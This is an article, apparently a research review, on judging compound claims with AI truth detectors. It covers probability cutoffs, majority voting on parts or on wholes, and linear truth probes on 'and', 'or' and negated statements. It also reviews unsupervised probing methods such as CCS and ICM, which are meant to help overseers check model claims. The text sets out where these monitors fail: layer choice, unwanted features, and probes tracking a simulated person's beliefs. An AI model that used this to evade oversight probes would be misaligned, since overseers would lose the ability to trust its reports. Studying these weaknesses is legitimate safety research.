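Suppose a detector accepts any claim to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.75. If A and B are independent, with P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8, the detector accepts each claim separately but rejects "A and B" when judging it directly, because the combined claim has a probability of 0.72. The detector's probabilities are coherent. The conflict comes from applying the cutoff to each part and then discarding the probabilities.

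The lottery paradox, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, is an extreme case. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.999. A detector with a cutoff of 0.99 accepts all 1,000 claims, but their conjunction, "every ticket will lose", is certainly false.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. Both attitudes are reasonable. If the book has 200 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 13%. The paradox arises even if the author's statements are all consistent with each other, unlike the claims in the lottery paradox.

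Kyburg used the name "conjunctivitis" for the mistaken inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) includes it among the invalid inferences that a language model should reject.

When a detector gives inconsistent verdicts on a claim and its parts, an overseer can infer that at least one verdict is wrong, but the paradoxes show that the detector may not be malfunctioning. In the lottery, the wrong verdict is the one about the winning ticket, and no detector could have avoided it without knowing the result of the draw.

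"Or" claims have the opposite problem. If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, both fail the 0.75 cutoff, but "A or B" has a probability of 0.84 and passes. Combining the separate verdicts on A and B would reject "A or B", even though it is probably true.

The simplest remedy is to combine the probabilities before applying a cutoff. If the overseer needs a yes-or-no verdict on each part, the cutoff for the parts has to be stricter. The lower bound implies that to guarantee an "and" claim is at least 95% likely, the parts' probabilities of being false must add up to no more than 5%. With five parts, a probability of 99% for each is enough, even if the parts aren't independent.

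The same budget applies to a chain of reasoning. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a classical result by Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams to models whose probabilities are not fully coherent. Suppose an argument has n steps, each of which adds m premises with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Let δ be the most by which the model's probabilities can break the bound at any step. Then:

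doubt about the conclusion ≤ doubt about the starting point + n(mε + δ)

If a coherent model gives the starting claim a probability of 95%, and each of ten steps adds one premise with a probability of 99%, the model must give the conclusion a probability of at least 85%. If δ is 0.02, this minimum falls to 65%. Real models violate the rules of probability, so small inconsistencies can matter over a long chain.

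### Voting on the parts or on the whole

An overseer who distrusts a single detector may use several and go with the majority. For a compound claim, the result can depend on whether the overseer takes the majority verdict on the whole claim or on each part.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Detector 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Detector 3 | reject | accept | reject |
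| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each detector's own verdicts are consistent. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first studied in courts with several judges. The overseer has to either take votes on the parts and derive the verdict on the whole from the results, or take a vote on the whole directly.

In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compared how often the two procedures reach the truth. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a department voting on whether a professor deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Each voter has the same probability p of judging each requirement correctly, all errors are independent, and each requirement is met with probability q.

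Voting on the parts is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons, because a different majority can be right about each part, whereas voting on the whole needs a single majority that is right about both. If only the final verdict matters, voting on the parts is still usually better, but voting on the whole can do better when there are few voters, each voter is unreliable, and the parts are seldom true. In those conditions the claim is usually false, and voting on the whole more often rejects it by luck.

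Their formulas give these accuracies when each part is true half the time:

| Detectors | Accuracy per part | Voting on the parts | Voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 90% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% |

In the last row, each detector accepts a true conjunction only if it is right about both parts, which happens 36% of the time. A majority vote among many detectors therefore rejects almost every true conjunction. Adding detectors makes this worse unless each is right about a part more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half).

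The higher score for voting on the whole in the first row is weak evidence that it works better, since rejecting every claim would score 75%, more than either procedure. Voting on the parts has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 59%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for AI detectors. If ten judges are equivalent to three or four independent ones, the results for small groups may be a better guide than those for 101 voters, although sharing errors is not exactly the same as having fewer voters.

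Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, objected to one of Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparisons. It favored voting on the parts because it counted the procedure based on whole sets of verdicts as wrong whenever no complete set had an absolute majority. Hartmann and Sprenger let the most popular set win instead. Voting on the parts still did best at getting every verdict right, even without assuming that the parts are independent and equally likely to be true. They still assumed that the voters' errors are independent.

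Getting every verdict right matters if someone will act on the reasons for the combined verdict. If the detectors reject the coding agent's message because they wrongly conclude that the leak remains, a programmer may waste a day looking for it when the real problem is in the failing test.

One weakness of voting on the parts is that the result can depend on how far the overseer splits the claim. For example, three detectors might judge "(A or B) and (C or D)". Detector 1 accepts only A and C, detector 2 accepts only B and D, and detector 3 accepts nothing. If they vote on the four atomic claims, they reject each claim by two to one, so the whole fails. If they vote on "A or B" and on "C or D", they accept both by two to one, so the whole passes.

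Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction, because the average of coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent. But the overseer has to average the probabilities for the whole claim as well as for its parts. Suppose one detector gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both treat A and B as independent. Their probabilities for "A and B" are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The averages for A and B are 0.5 each, and multiplying those gives 0.25.

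### Making a confident belief look unreasonable

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has warned that splitting can serve as an argument against almost any confident belief. Suppose Alice is 90% confident in a complicated claim. A critic splits it into eleven conjuncts and asks for the probability of each one, given that the earlier ones are true. By the chain rule, the answers have to multiply to 0.9. If none of them were above 99%, the product would be at most

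0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895

So at least one must be above 99%. The critic then argues that nobody could know enough about such a complicated matter to be that sure of anything.

The arithmetic is correct, but the critic's conclusion doesn't follow. For example, an urn holds 110 balls, 11 of them red, and Alice is correctly 90% confident that a ball drawn at random won't be red. Her claim can be split into eleven parts, one for each red ball, such as "it won't be red ball 1". The first part has a probability of 109/110, or 99.1%. The probability of each later part, given that the earlier ones are true, is slightly lower, falling to 99/100 for the last, and the product of all eleven is 0.9. Ten of the eleven are above 99%, yet Alice isn't overconfident about any of them. Each part is very likely because it rules out only a small share of the ways the whole claim could be false.

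The exercise can still reveal an inconsistency. If Alice answers 95% each time, her answers multiply to 57%, so she has to change something. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether 90% was too high or the answers for the parts were too low, and people may be reluctant to give numbers close to 100%.

If a detector's confidence never exceeds 95%, multiplying its probabilities for eleven conjuncts gives at most 57%, however strong the evidence is. Before multiplying, an overseer should check that the detector is well calibrated near 100%, which takes many labeled examples because errors there are rare.

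Shah concludes that splitting a disputed claim helps only if both sides accept the split, since most of the disagreement is probably about how to divide the claim. Whoever chooses the split can also make a claim seem more likely by listing many ways it could be true. Eleven independent possibilities with a probability of 5% each give a 43% chance that at least one is true.

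## Whether probes trained on simple statements work on compound ones

Researchers usually train truth probes on short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but the claims an overseer has to judge are often compound. If a probe trained on simple statements also classifies compound ones correctly, the overseer can run it once on the whole claim without splitting it. Otherwise, splitting is useful because it gives the probe only the kind of statement it can handle.

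### From labeled statements to a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for Meta's Llama 2 models using a method that later studies followed. They wrote true and false statements from templates, for example one true and one false location for each of several hundred cities. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the final period. They chose that position after an experiment in which copying activations from around the end of a true statement into the model's processing of a false one shifted its answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

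Their simplest probe, called mass-mean, needs no fitting. Its weights are the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Logistic regression classified statements about as well as mass-mean probing, but its direction had less effect on the model's answers. The researchers learned both directions from statements about cities, then added each to the 13B model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. The mass-mean direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way towards its answers for true statements, while the logistic regression direction moved them 13%.

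Wording alone doesn't explain how well these probes transfer to new topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the words of the city statements and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. The classifier scored 50%, while the published probes scored 96% on the 13B model and 99% on the 70B model.

### A balanced test for "and" and "or"

To test probes on compound statements, Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of statements about cities with "It is the case both that … and that …" or "It is the case either that … or that …". They wanted the two parts to be independent and half of the compounds to be true. Each part of an "and" statement therefore had to be true with probability p, where p² = 1/2, so p = 1/√2, or about 0.71. For an "or" statement, 1 − (1 − p)² = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

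Even on such a balanced set, a probe can score well without detecting whether the compound statement is true. The table shows the scores that some hypothetical probes would get if they detected the truth of each part without error.

| What the probe responds to | Accuracy on "and" | Accuracy on "or" | AUROC on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the last part is true | 79% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Number of true parts, accepting one or more | 59% | 100% | 1 |
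| Number of true parts, accepting only two | 100% | 59% | 1 |
| Whether the whole is true | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A probe that only counts true parts gets a perfect AUROC on both the "and" set and the "or" set, because every true compound in a set has more true parts than every false one. AUROC therefore can't show whether the model has combined the parts, and accuracy can show this only if "and" and "or" statements share a cutoff. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's average activation before applying a probe, which in effect gives each dataset its own cutoff. The average number of true parts is 1.41 in the "and" set and 0.59 in the "or" set, so a counting probe with those cutoffs would classify every statement correctly.

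A sharper test would join one true and one false statement, first with "and" and then with "or", and check whether the "or" version scores higher. A probe that only counts true parts would give both versions the same score.

The word "either" causes another difficulty, because "either … or" can be taken to mean that only one part is true. In about 17% of the true "or" statements, both parts are true. If a model treated those statements as false, a probe that correctly detected this would be scored as wrong.

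Marks and Tegmark's main results average over simple and compound test sets, so a high average doesn't by itself show that probes work on compound statements. Those averages were higher for the larger models. In the 13B model, true and false conjunctions separated in later layers than true and false simple statements did, as one would expect if the model has to judge the parts before combining them.

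### What a linear probe can read

Suppose the activations contain the truth values of A and B along two separate directions, with a and b equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe can then compute any score of the form

s = αa + βb + c

This is enough for "and", because a + b − 1.5 is positive only when both parts are true. It is also enough for "or", because a + b − 0.5 is positive when at least one part is true.

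A linear probe can't classify every case of exclusive "or" (XOR) correctly if its score is a constant c, plus α when the first part is true and β when the second part is true. The score would have to be positive when exactly one part is true and negative otherwise. But the scores for the two cases with one true part add up to α + β + 2c, and so do the scores for "both true" and "both false". The same number can't be both positive and negative, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if they are equally common.

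If the model itself computes the exclusive "or" and stores it along another direction as x, a linear probe can read every combination of two truth values. For example:

A and B = (a + b − x)/2

A or B = (a + b + x)/2

In a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks reported that models seem to represent the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is present) even when the combination has no obvious use. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not". Linear probes on Llama 2 13B detected the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly. When he scrambled the model's weights, probes could still detect each feature but were at most 75% accurate on the XOR, so the direction that represents it seems to be a product of training. One commenter had trouble replicating the result on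 another model, where probes were over 90% accurate on the single features but at most 75% accurate on their XOR. The commenter called this a low-confidence, preliminary result.

A probe trained only on simple statements can't learn special weights for a, b and x, so it works on compounds only if the model represents the truth of the whole along the same direction as the truth of a simple statement. The model may also have a direction for "true or compound, but not both", which is identical to truth on simple statements but the opposite of truth on compounds. Training on simple statements alone can't distinguish this direction from truth.

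The size of the damage depends on how strong the unwanted feature is. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose the unwanted feature varies r times as much as truth does, along a perpendicular direction. Up to a constant factor, a mass-mean probe trained on simple statements gives these scores:

simple statements: τ(1 + r²)

compound statements: τ(1 − r²)

If both features are equally strong, r is 1 and the probe can't distinguish true compounds from false ones. With r = 0.5, the score shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign. Marks's results suggest that the unwanted feature is often weak. A truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements. However, a probe trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements containing "not".

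### Training on negations helps with compounds

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with "not" in the same way. They approximate a statement's activations as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, so it can fail on negated statements. Training on both kinds lets the researchers separate t_G from t_P.

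They then tested 500 "and" statements and 500 "or" statements for each of six topics. Adding negated statements to the training data improved the separation of true and false compounds, and adding compounds as well improved it only marginally more. This is encouraging for judging whole claims directly, because simple statements and their negations are much easier to collect than labeled compounds of every form.

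Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier, TTPD, that applies logistic regression to two scores for each statement, one along t_G and one along a direction separating affirmative from negated statements. On compound statements, it was more accurate than ordinary logistic regression and CCS, which trains without truth labels. Accuracy is a harder test than AUROC here because it depends on a cutoff learned from simple statements. The cutoff is also a weak point. On simple city statements, TTPD made about 200 errors, almost all of them false statements it classified as true, even though t_G ranked every true statement above every false one.

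In five of the six topics, both parts of each "or" statement concern the same subject. For example, one statement is that the Spanish word "carne" means "meat" or "seven". At most one part can be true, so the parts aren't independent. Only the statements about general scientific facts join independent parts.

Probes trained only on simple statements also seem to miss some of the information about whether compounds are true. After Bürger and colleagues removed the directions t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe trained on simple city statements no longer worked on other topics. Adding conjunctions to its training data restored its performance on compounds about other topics. The activations therefore contain some information about the truth of compounds outside those two directions, though the researchers estimate that it accounts for only a minor part of the variation.

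### "And" is easier than "or"

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran a broader comparison on nearly the same statements. The six topics were animal classes, city locations, chemical symbols, inventors' home countries, Spanish translations and scientific facts. They trained four probes on atomic statements from all six topics, including negated ones:

- logistic regression
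- a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements
- mass-mean
- a small neural network, which isn't limited to a single direction

As a control, the same probes were trained on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. Their AUROC on held-out statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the real model. The probes on the real model therefore relied on something it had learned.

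All four probes passed the researchers' test on both "and" and "or" statements in Llama 3.1 8B. They did notably better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model may find the truth of "or" statements harder to interpret. The unusual construction of the "or" statements can't be the whole explanation, because those about cities and inventors have the same construction and didn't show as clear a gap.

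However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as successful generalization, which is a low standard. A probe that read only the last part of each compound would score 0.79 on "and" statements and 0.75 on most of the "or" sets. The facts in the test compounds also appeared in the training statements, so the experiment tests only whether a probe can handle a new sentence structure. An overseer would usually need a probe that can handle a new structure and new facts together.

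Probes did better on both compound and negated statements when the model was more capable. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes succeeded by the same standard on none of the six topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The gap between "and" and "or" in an 8B model may therefore be a poor guide to current frontier models, which are far more capable than any model in these experiments.

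The gap may stem from how truth directions form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced such a direction in a one-layer toy model. They trained it on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Tracking whether the text so far is true helps the model predict what comes next. If larger models acquire their truth directions this way, one false part might lower the score of everything around it. That would give the right verdict on an "and" statement but the wrong one on an "or" statement whose other part is true.

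### Longer claims and later layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested probes on statements that combine more than two facts, mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't test "or" directly, but some of their statements can be rewritten using it. For example, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" is equivalent to ten alternatives joined by "or", one for each possible pair of cities. Each alternative is a conjunction stating that those two cities are in Germany and the other three aren't.

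In layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated statements and on conjunctions of two facts, but much worse on the five-city statements. Training on a two-city version, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", didn't help (AUROC 0.57 on the five-city statements), presumably because that statement is just a conjunction. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained much of the answer, but not along the direction that worked for shorter claims. Poulis and colleagues found that performance began to break down at three cities. They caution that longer lists also make the sentences longer, so they can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

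Splitting looks most useful for this kind of claim. The overseer could run the probe on "The city of Athens is in Germany" and four similar statements, then use a program to count how many the probe classifies as true. Poulis and colleagues didn't try this, but their probe ranked such single facts almost perfectly. If it classified each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right about 90% of the time.

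Their results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on single facts was nearly perfect on those facts but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An overseer who picked an early layer because the probe did well on simple statements would get wrong verdicts on parts that contained "not". Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both used layer 12 for their main 8B models. Poulis and colleagues describe that layer as transitional, where t_G and t_P still account for about equal shares of the truth-related variation. Some of the weakness on compounds in the earlier studies may come from reading activations at too early a layer.

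The prompt also matters. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions they found for single facts, negations and conjunctions were almost perpendicular to those found without it. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail if the overseer later puts a question before each part of a claim.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of these probes assume that the model treats every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use a probe with more than two classes and find that the model treats some statements as neither. One example might be a claim about the location of a village that never appeared in the training data.

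A two-way probe still has to put such a statement on one side of its cutoff. If it happens to accept the statement, joining it to a true one with "and" produces a compound that also seems to pass. A three-way probe can return "neither" for that part, and the overseer can then combine the verdicts using a table devised by the logician Stephen Kleene:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
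| true | neither | neither | true |
| false | neither | false | neither |
| neither | neither | neither | neither |

As with the "uncertain" verdicts in TRUST Agents, an unknown part doesn't matter if the other part already determines whether the whole claim is true. But the table loses information when the parts are related. "The village is in Peru or it is not in Peru" must be true, yet the table returns "neither" because both parts are unknown. Judging the whole statement directly could give the right answer.

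The table also assumes that "neither" means "unknown". Some statements seem to lack a truth value even when all the facts are known. If half of the servers are up, "the servers are up" seems wrong, but so does "the servers are not up". *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested how seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters label such pairs when asked directly. With a plain prompt, the models answered "neither" to both statements in at most 15% of cases. Most models usually rejected both in some other way, often by calling both false. A different prompt raised the share of "neither" answers to both statements from 1% to 56% for one model, Yi 1.5 9B. Splitting the claim into one statement per server gives each part a clear answer, but the overseer still has to decide whether a mixed result makes the original claim false or leaves it without a truth value.

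## Training a probe without labels by using "and" and "or"

Researchers had to know which training statements were true to fit the probes described so far. An overseer may not know this for the claims that matter most, such as research results that nobody has checked. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth has to obey the rules of logic, and that few of its other features will. Their method, CCS, uses only the rule for negation, but a probe could also use the rules for "and" and "or".

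### How CCS works

CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions without answers.

1. Write each question with both answers. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻. One of them is true, but nobody has to know which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe might simply learn to tell the two words apart.
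4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all the pairs.
5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The two losses are:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is 0.01, because the two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1. The confidence loss is 0.04, and the averaged answer is 0.85. The method needs both losses, because a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that gave 0 to everything would have no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1.

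Neither loss determines which group of statements is the true one. If a probe satisfies both perfectly, so does a probe that gives all the opposite answers. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. In an appendix, they explain how "and" and "or" could in principle identify the true group. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statement must therefore be the false group, provided the model can evaluate compound statements.

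CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When absurd questions and answers preceded the real question, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly to 83.8%. But correct answers before the question had similar effects, so the extra text may only have confused the model. The researchers did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

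### Other features that satisfy the same rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the losses without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − h]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. No truth detector could achieve a lower loss, even though this probe only detects whether the question has the property.

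The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. The researchers therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews labeled as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews dropped to chance. In many runs, it sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

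Both versions of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that responded to "Banana" alone would score them equally and break the consistency rule. The probe must have responded to a combination such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". This is an exclusive "or" of the word and the label, the kind that models seemed to represent in Marks's experiments.

A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random, the probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. In another test, Alice answered example questions correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Although the prompt did not give her opinion on the final text, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The runs differed only in their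 random starting weights.

Logic may also contribute little to CCS when it works. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that takes the difference between the activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This form of principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the consistency rule and scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree more often than their accuracies would predict. Perhaps the accuracy of CCS comes mostly from the contrast pairs, in which case adding rules for "and" and "or" may not change much. Or the negation rule may be too weak, which would be a reason to add more rules.

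*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a fix that doesn't change the rules. The method groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts the averages within each group. If all the "Banana" prompts form one group, the unwanted feature is the same for every "positive" version in it, so the subtraction removes it. The subtraction would not remove an opinion that varies from claim to claim within a group.

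### A test on compound answers

The LessWrong post with the example about even numbers reports a 2024 experiment on whether CCS works for "and" and "or". The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions, each with several correct and incorrect answers. Some prompts proposed one answer to a question, and others proposed two, joined by "and" or "or". Every prompt ended in "True" or "False", which made the contrast pair. Each kind had about 1,600 prompts, half of them correct.

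The author trained CCS probes on each set and on all three together, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, then tested them on every set. Probes with random weights served as a lower baseline, and logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of prompt as the test served as an upper baseline. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Llama 2, simple | Llama 2, "and" | Llama 2, "or" | Llama 3, simple | Llama 3, "and" | Llama 3, "or" |
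|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS trained on simple answers | 75.9 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
| CCS trained on "and" | 60.5 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 57.9 |
| CCS trained on "or" | 71.9 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| CCS trained on all three | 70.7 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 59.5 |
| Random weights | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| Trained with labels | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.9 |

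Random probes score above 50%, presumably because each gets the better of its two possible labelings.

In the post's table for Llama 2, probes trained on simple answers scored only about one point lower on "and" than on simple answers, and 13 points higher on "and" than the probes trained on it. These results are better than the post's summary suggests, since it says such probes are unlikely to transfer to compound answers. In Llama 3, the probes trained on simple answers beat random probes on "or" by about six points, although the summary describes performance there as random. That difference is too small to be useful, but it is probably not due to luck.

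Probes trained on simple answers did no better in Llama 3 than in Llama 2, but probes trained on "and" gained about 14 points on both simple and "and" prompts. Probes with similar scores may still get different questions right. In Llama 2, probes trained on "and" made no mistakes on only 36%, on average, of the questions that a probe trained on simple answers got entirely right, compared with 78% in Llama 3.

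"Or" was hard for every CCS probe, including those trained on it. The author suspects that the model mixes the inclusive and exclusive readings. Suppose the model always reads "or" as exclusive, and the probe detects what the model takes to be true about 76% of the time, as it does for simple answers. Ambiguity would then explain the whole drop to 64% only if both answers were correct in nearly half of the true "or" prompts. That is a large share, but it is possible because the questions have several correct answers. Labeled probes scored 97% on "or", so the activations contain enough information to classify the prompts, though part of that information may be wording that differs between correct and incorrect answers.

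Each CCS figure averages a small number of runs (six for Llama 3, and 12 or 34 for Llama 2), with a typical spread of four to eight points. This noise could explain the one-point gap between simple answers and "and", but not the larger gap between "and" and "or". More runs on the same questions would not show whether the results hold for other datasets or prompts. The author also needed the answer key to make half of each set correct. Without labels, an overseer who randomly paired answers from a balanced set would get mostly false "and" prompts and mostly true "or" prompts.

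### What the "and" and "or" losses would rule out

Training on all three sets did not help in this experiment, but it also did not tell the probe how the sets were related. For each compound, CCS required only that the "True" and "False" versions get opposite verdicts. The post proposes two further losses, which connect the verdict on a compound to the verdicts on its parts:

"and" loss = [p(A and B) − p(A)p(B)]²

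"or" loss = [p(A or B) − p(A) − p(B) + p(A)p(B)]²

Its author did not test them. The following analysis of the formulas is not a published result. The table shows which features could satisfy the formulas, assuming that the probe detects each feature perfectly and that p(A) is the probability it assigns to the "True" version of A.

| What the probe responds to | CCS losses | "And" loss | "Or" loss |
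|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the claim is false | 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
| Whether the last part is true | 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
| Nothing, giving 0.5 to every claim | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Nothing, accepting every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the claim contains a certain word | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Whether the claim lacks that word | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
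| The topic of a question that both parts answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether a person with firm, consistent opinions would agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new losses would identify which group of statements is true, much as Burns and colleagues suggested. If A is true and B is false, a reversed probe gives A a 0, B a 1 and "A and B" a 1. Under the "and" loss, the score for "A and B" should be 0 × 1 = 0, so the penalty is 1.

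The "and" and "or" rules would also exclude some superficial features. For example, "A and B" contains the word "banana" if either part does, so a probe that detects the word treats "and" as if it were "or". It always satisfies the "or" rule but breaks the "and" rule whenever only one part contains the word. A probe that detects the word's absence satisfies the "and" rule and breaks the "or" rule in those same cases. Since CCS can learn a feature in either direction, training would need both losses.

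The "and" and "or" losses don't rule out a probe that gives every claim the same verdict. A probe that gives every claim probability c satisfies both losses if c = c², which is true of 0 and 1 but not of 0.5. The new losses therefore can't replace the consistency loss, which prevents the probe from accepting both a claim and its negation. Even together, the four losses permit a probe that accepts every claim and rejects every negation. Step 3 of CCS prevents this by subtracting the averages. Afterwards, a linear probe's average score is the same for "True" and "False" versions, so it can't put all of one kind above its cutoff and all of the other below.

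In the TruthfulQA experiment, both parts of a compound answer the same question, so a feature such as "this question is about health" has the same value for A, B and the compound. If that value is 0 or 1, the feature satisfies both new losses. Joining answers to unrelated questions would make such a feature easier to exclude, because one part could be about health and the other about geography.

It would also help with the problem that the losses treat the parts as independent. Suppose A and B are two wordings of the same answer, and the probe gives each a probability of 0.5. "A and B" should then also get 0.5, but the loss has a target of 0.25, the product of the two probabilities, so it penalizes a coherent probe as heavily as an uninformative one. The penalty disappears if the probe moves its probabilities to 0 or 1, where the product rule matches the truth table, so the losses would reward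 overconfidence on related claims.

One alternative is to use a rule that holds whether or not the parts are independent:

P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

A loss based on this rule would never penalize a coherent probe. But it would be weaker, since a probe could satisfy it by giving every claim the same score or by swapping true and false. Either version of the loss would penalize a probe for correctly tracking a model that uses "or" in the exclusive sense.

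No choice of formula solves the problem in the last row of the table, which is the same problem as with the consistent flat-earther. Farquhar and colleagues anticipated it for methods that add rules beyond negation, because they expect powerful models to be able to represent what others believe. Burns had argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so an overseer could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

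Researchers could add the two losses to CCS and repeat the tests with random words and with Alice. If the words in the compound prompts are also random, the losses should make the probe less likely to learn "Banana" and "Shed". They should not help with Alice if her opinions on the compounds follow logically from her opinions on the parts.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Later work has applied logical rules to labels instead of to a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that score well on this formula:

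score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. For each claim, the researchers show the model the other claims with their labels and take the log probability it assigns to the remaining label, then add up the results. The constant α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to logical consistency. An inconsistency is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule. For example, if A and B are different answers to the same question, they cannot both be true, so "A and B" must be false.

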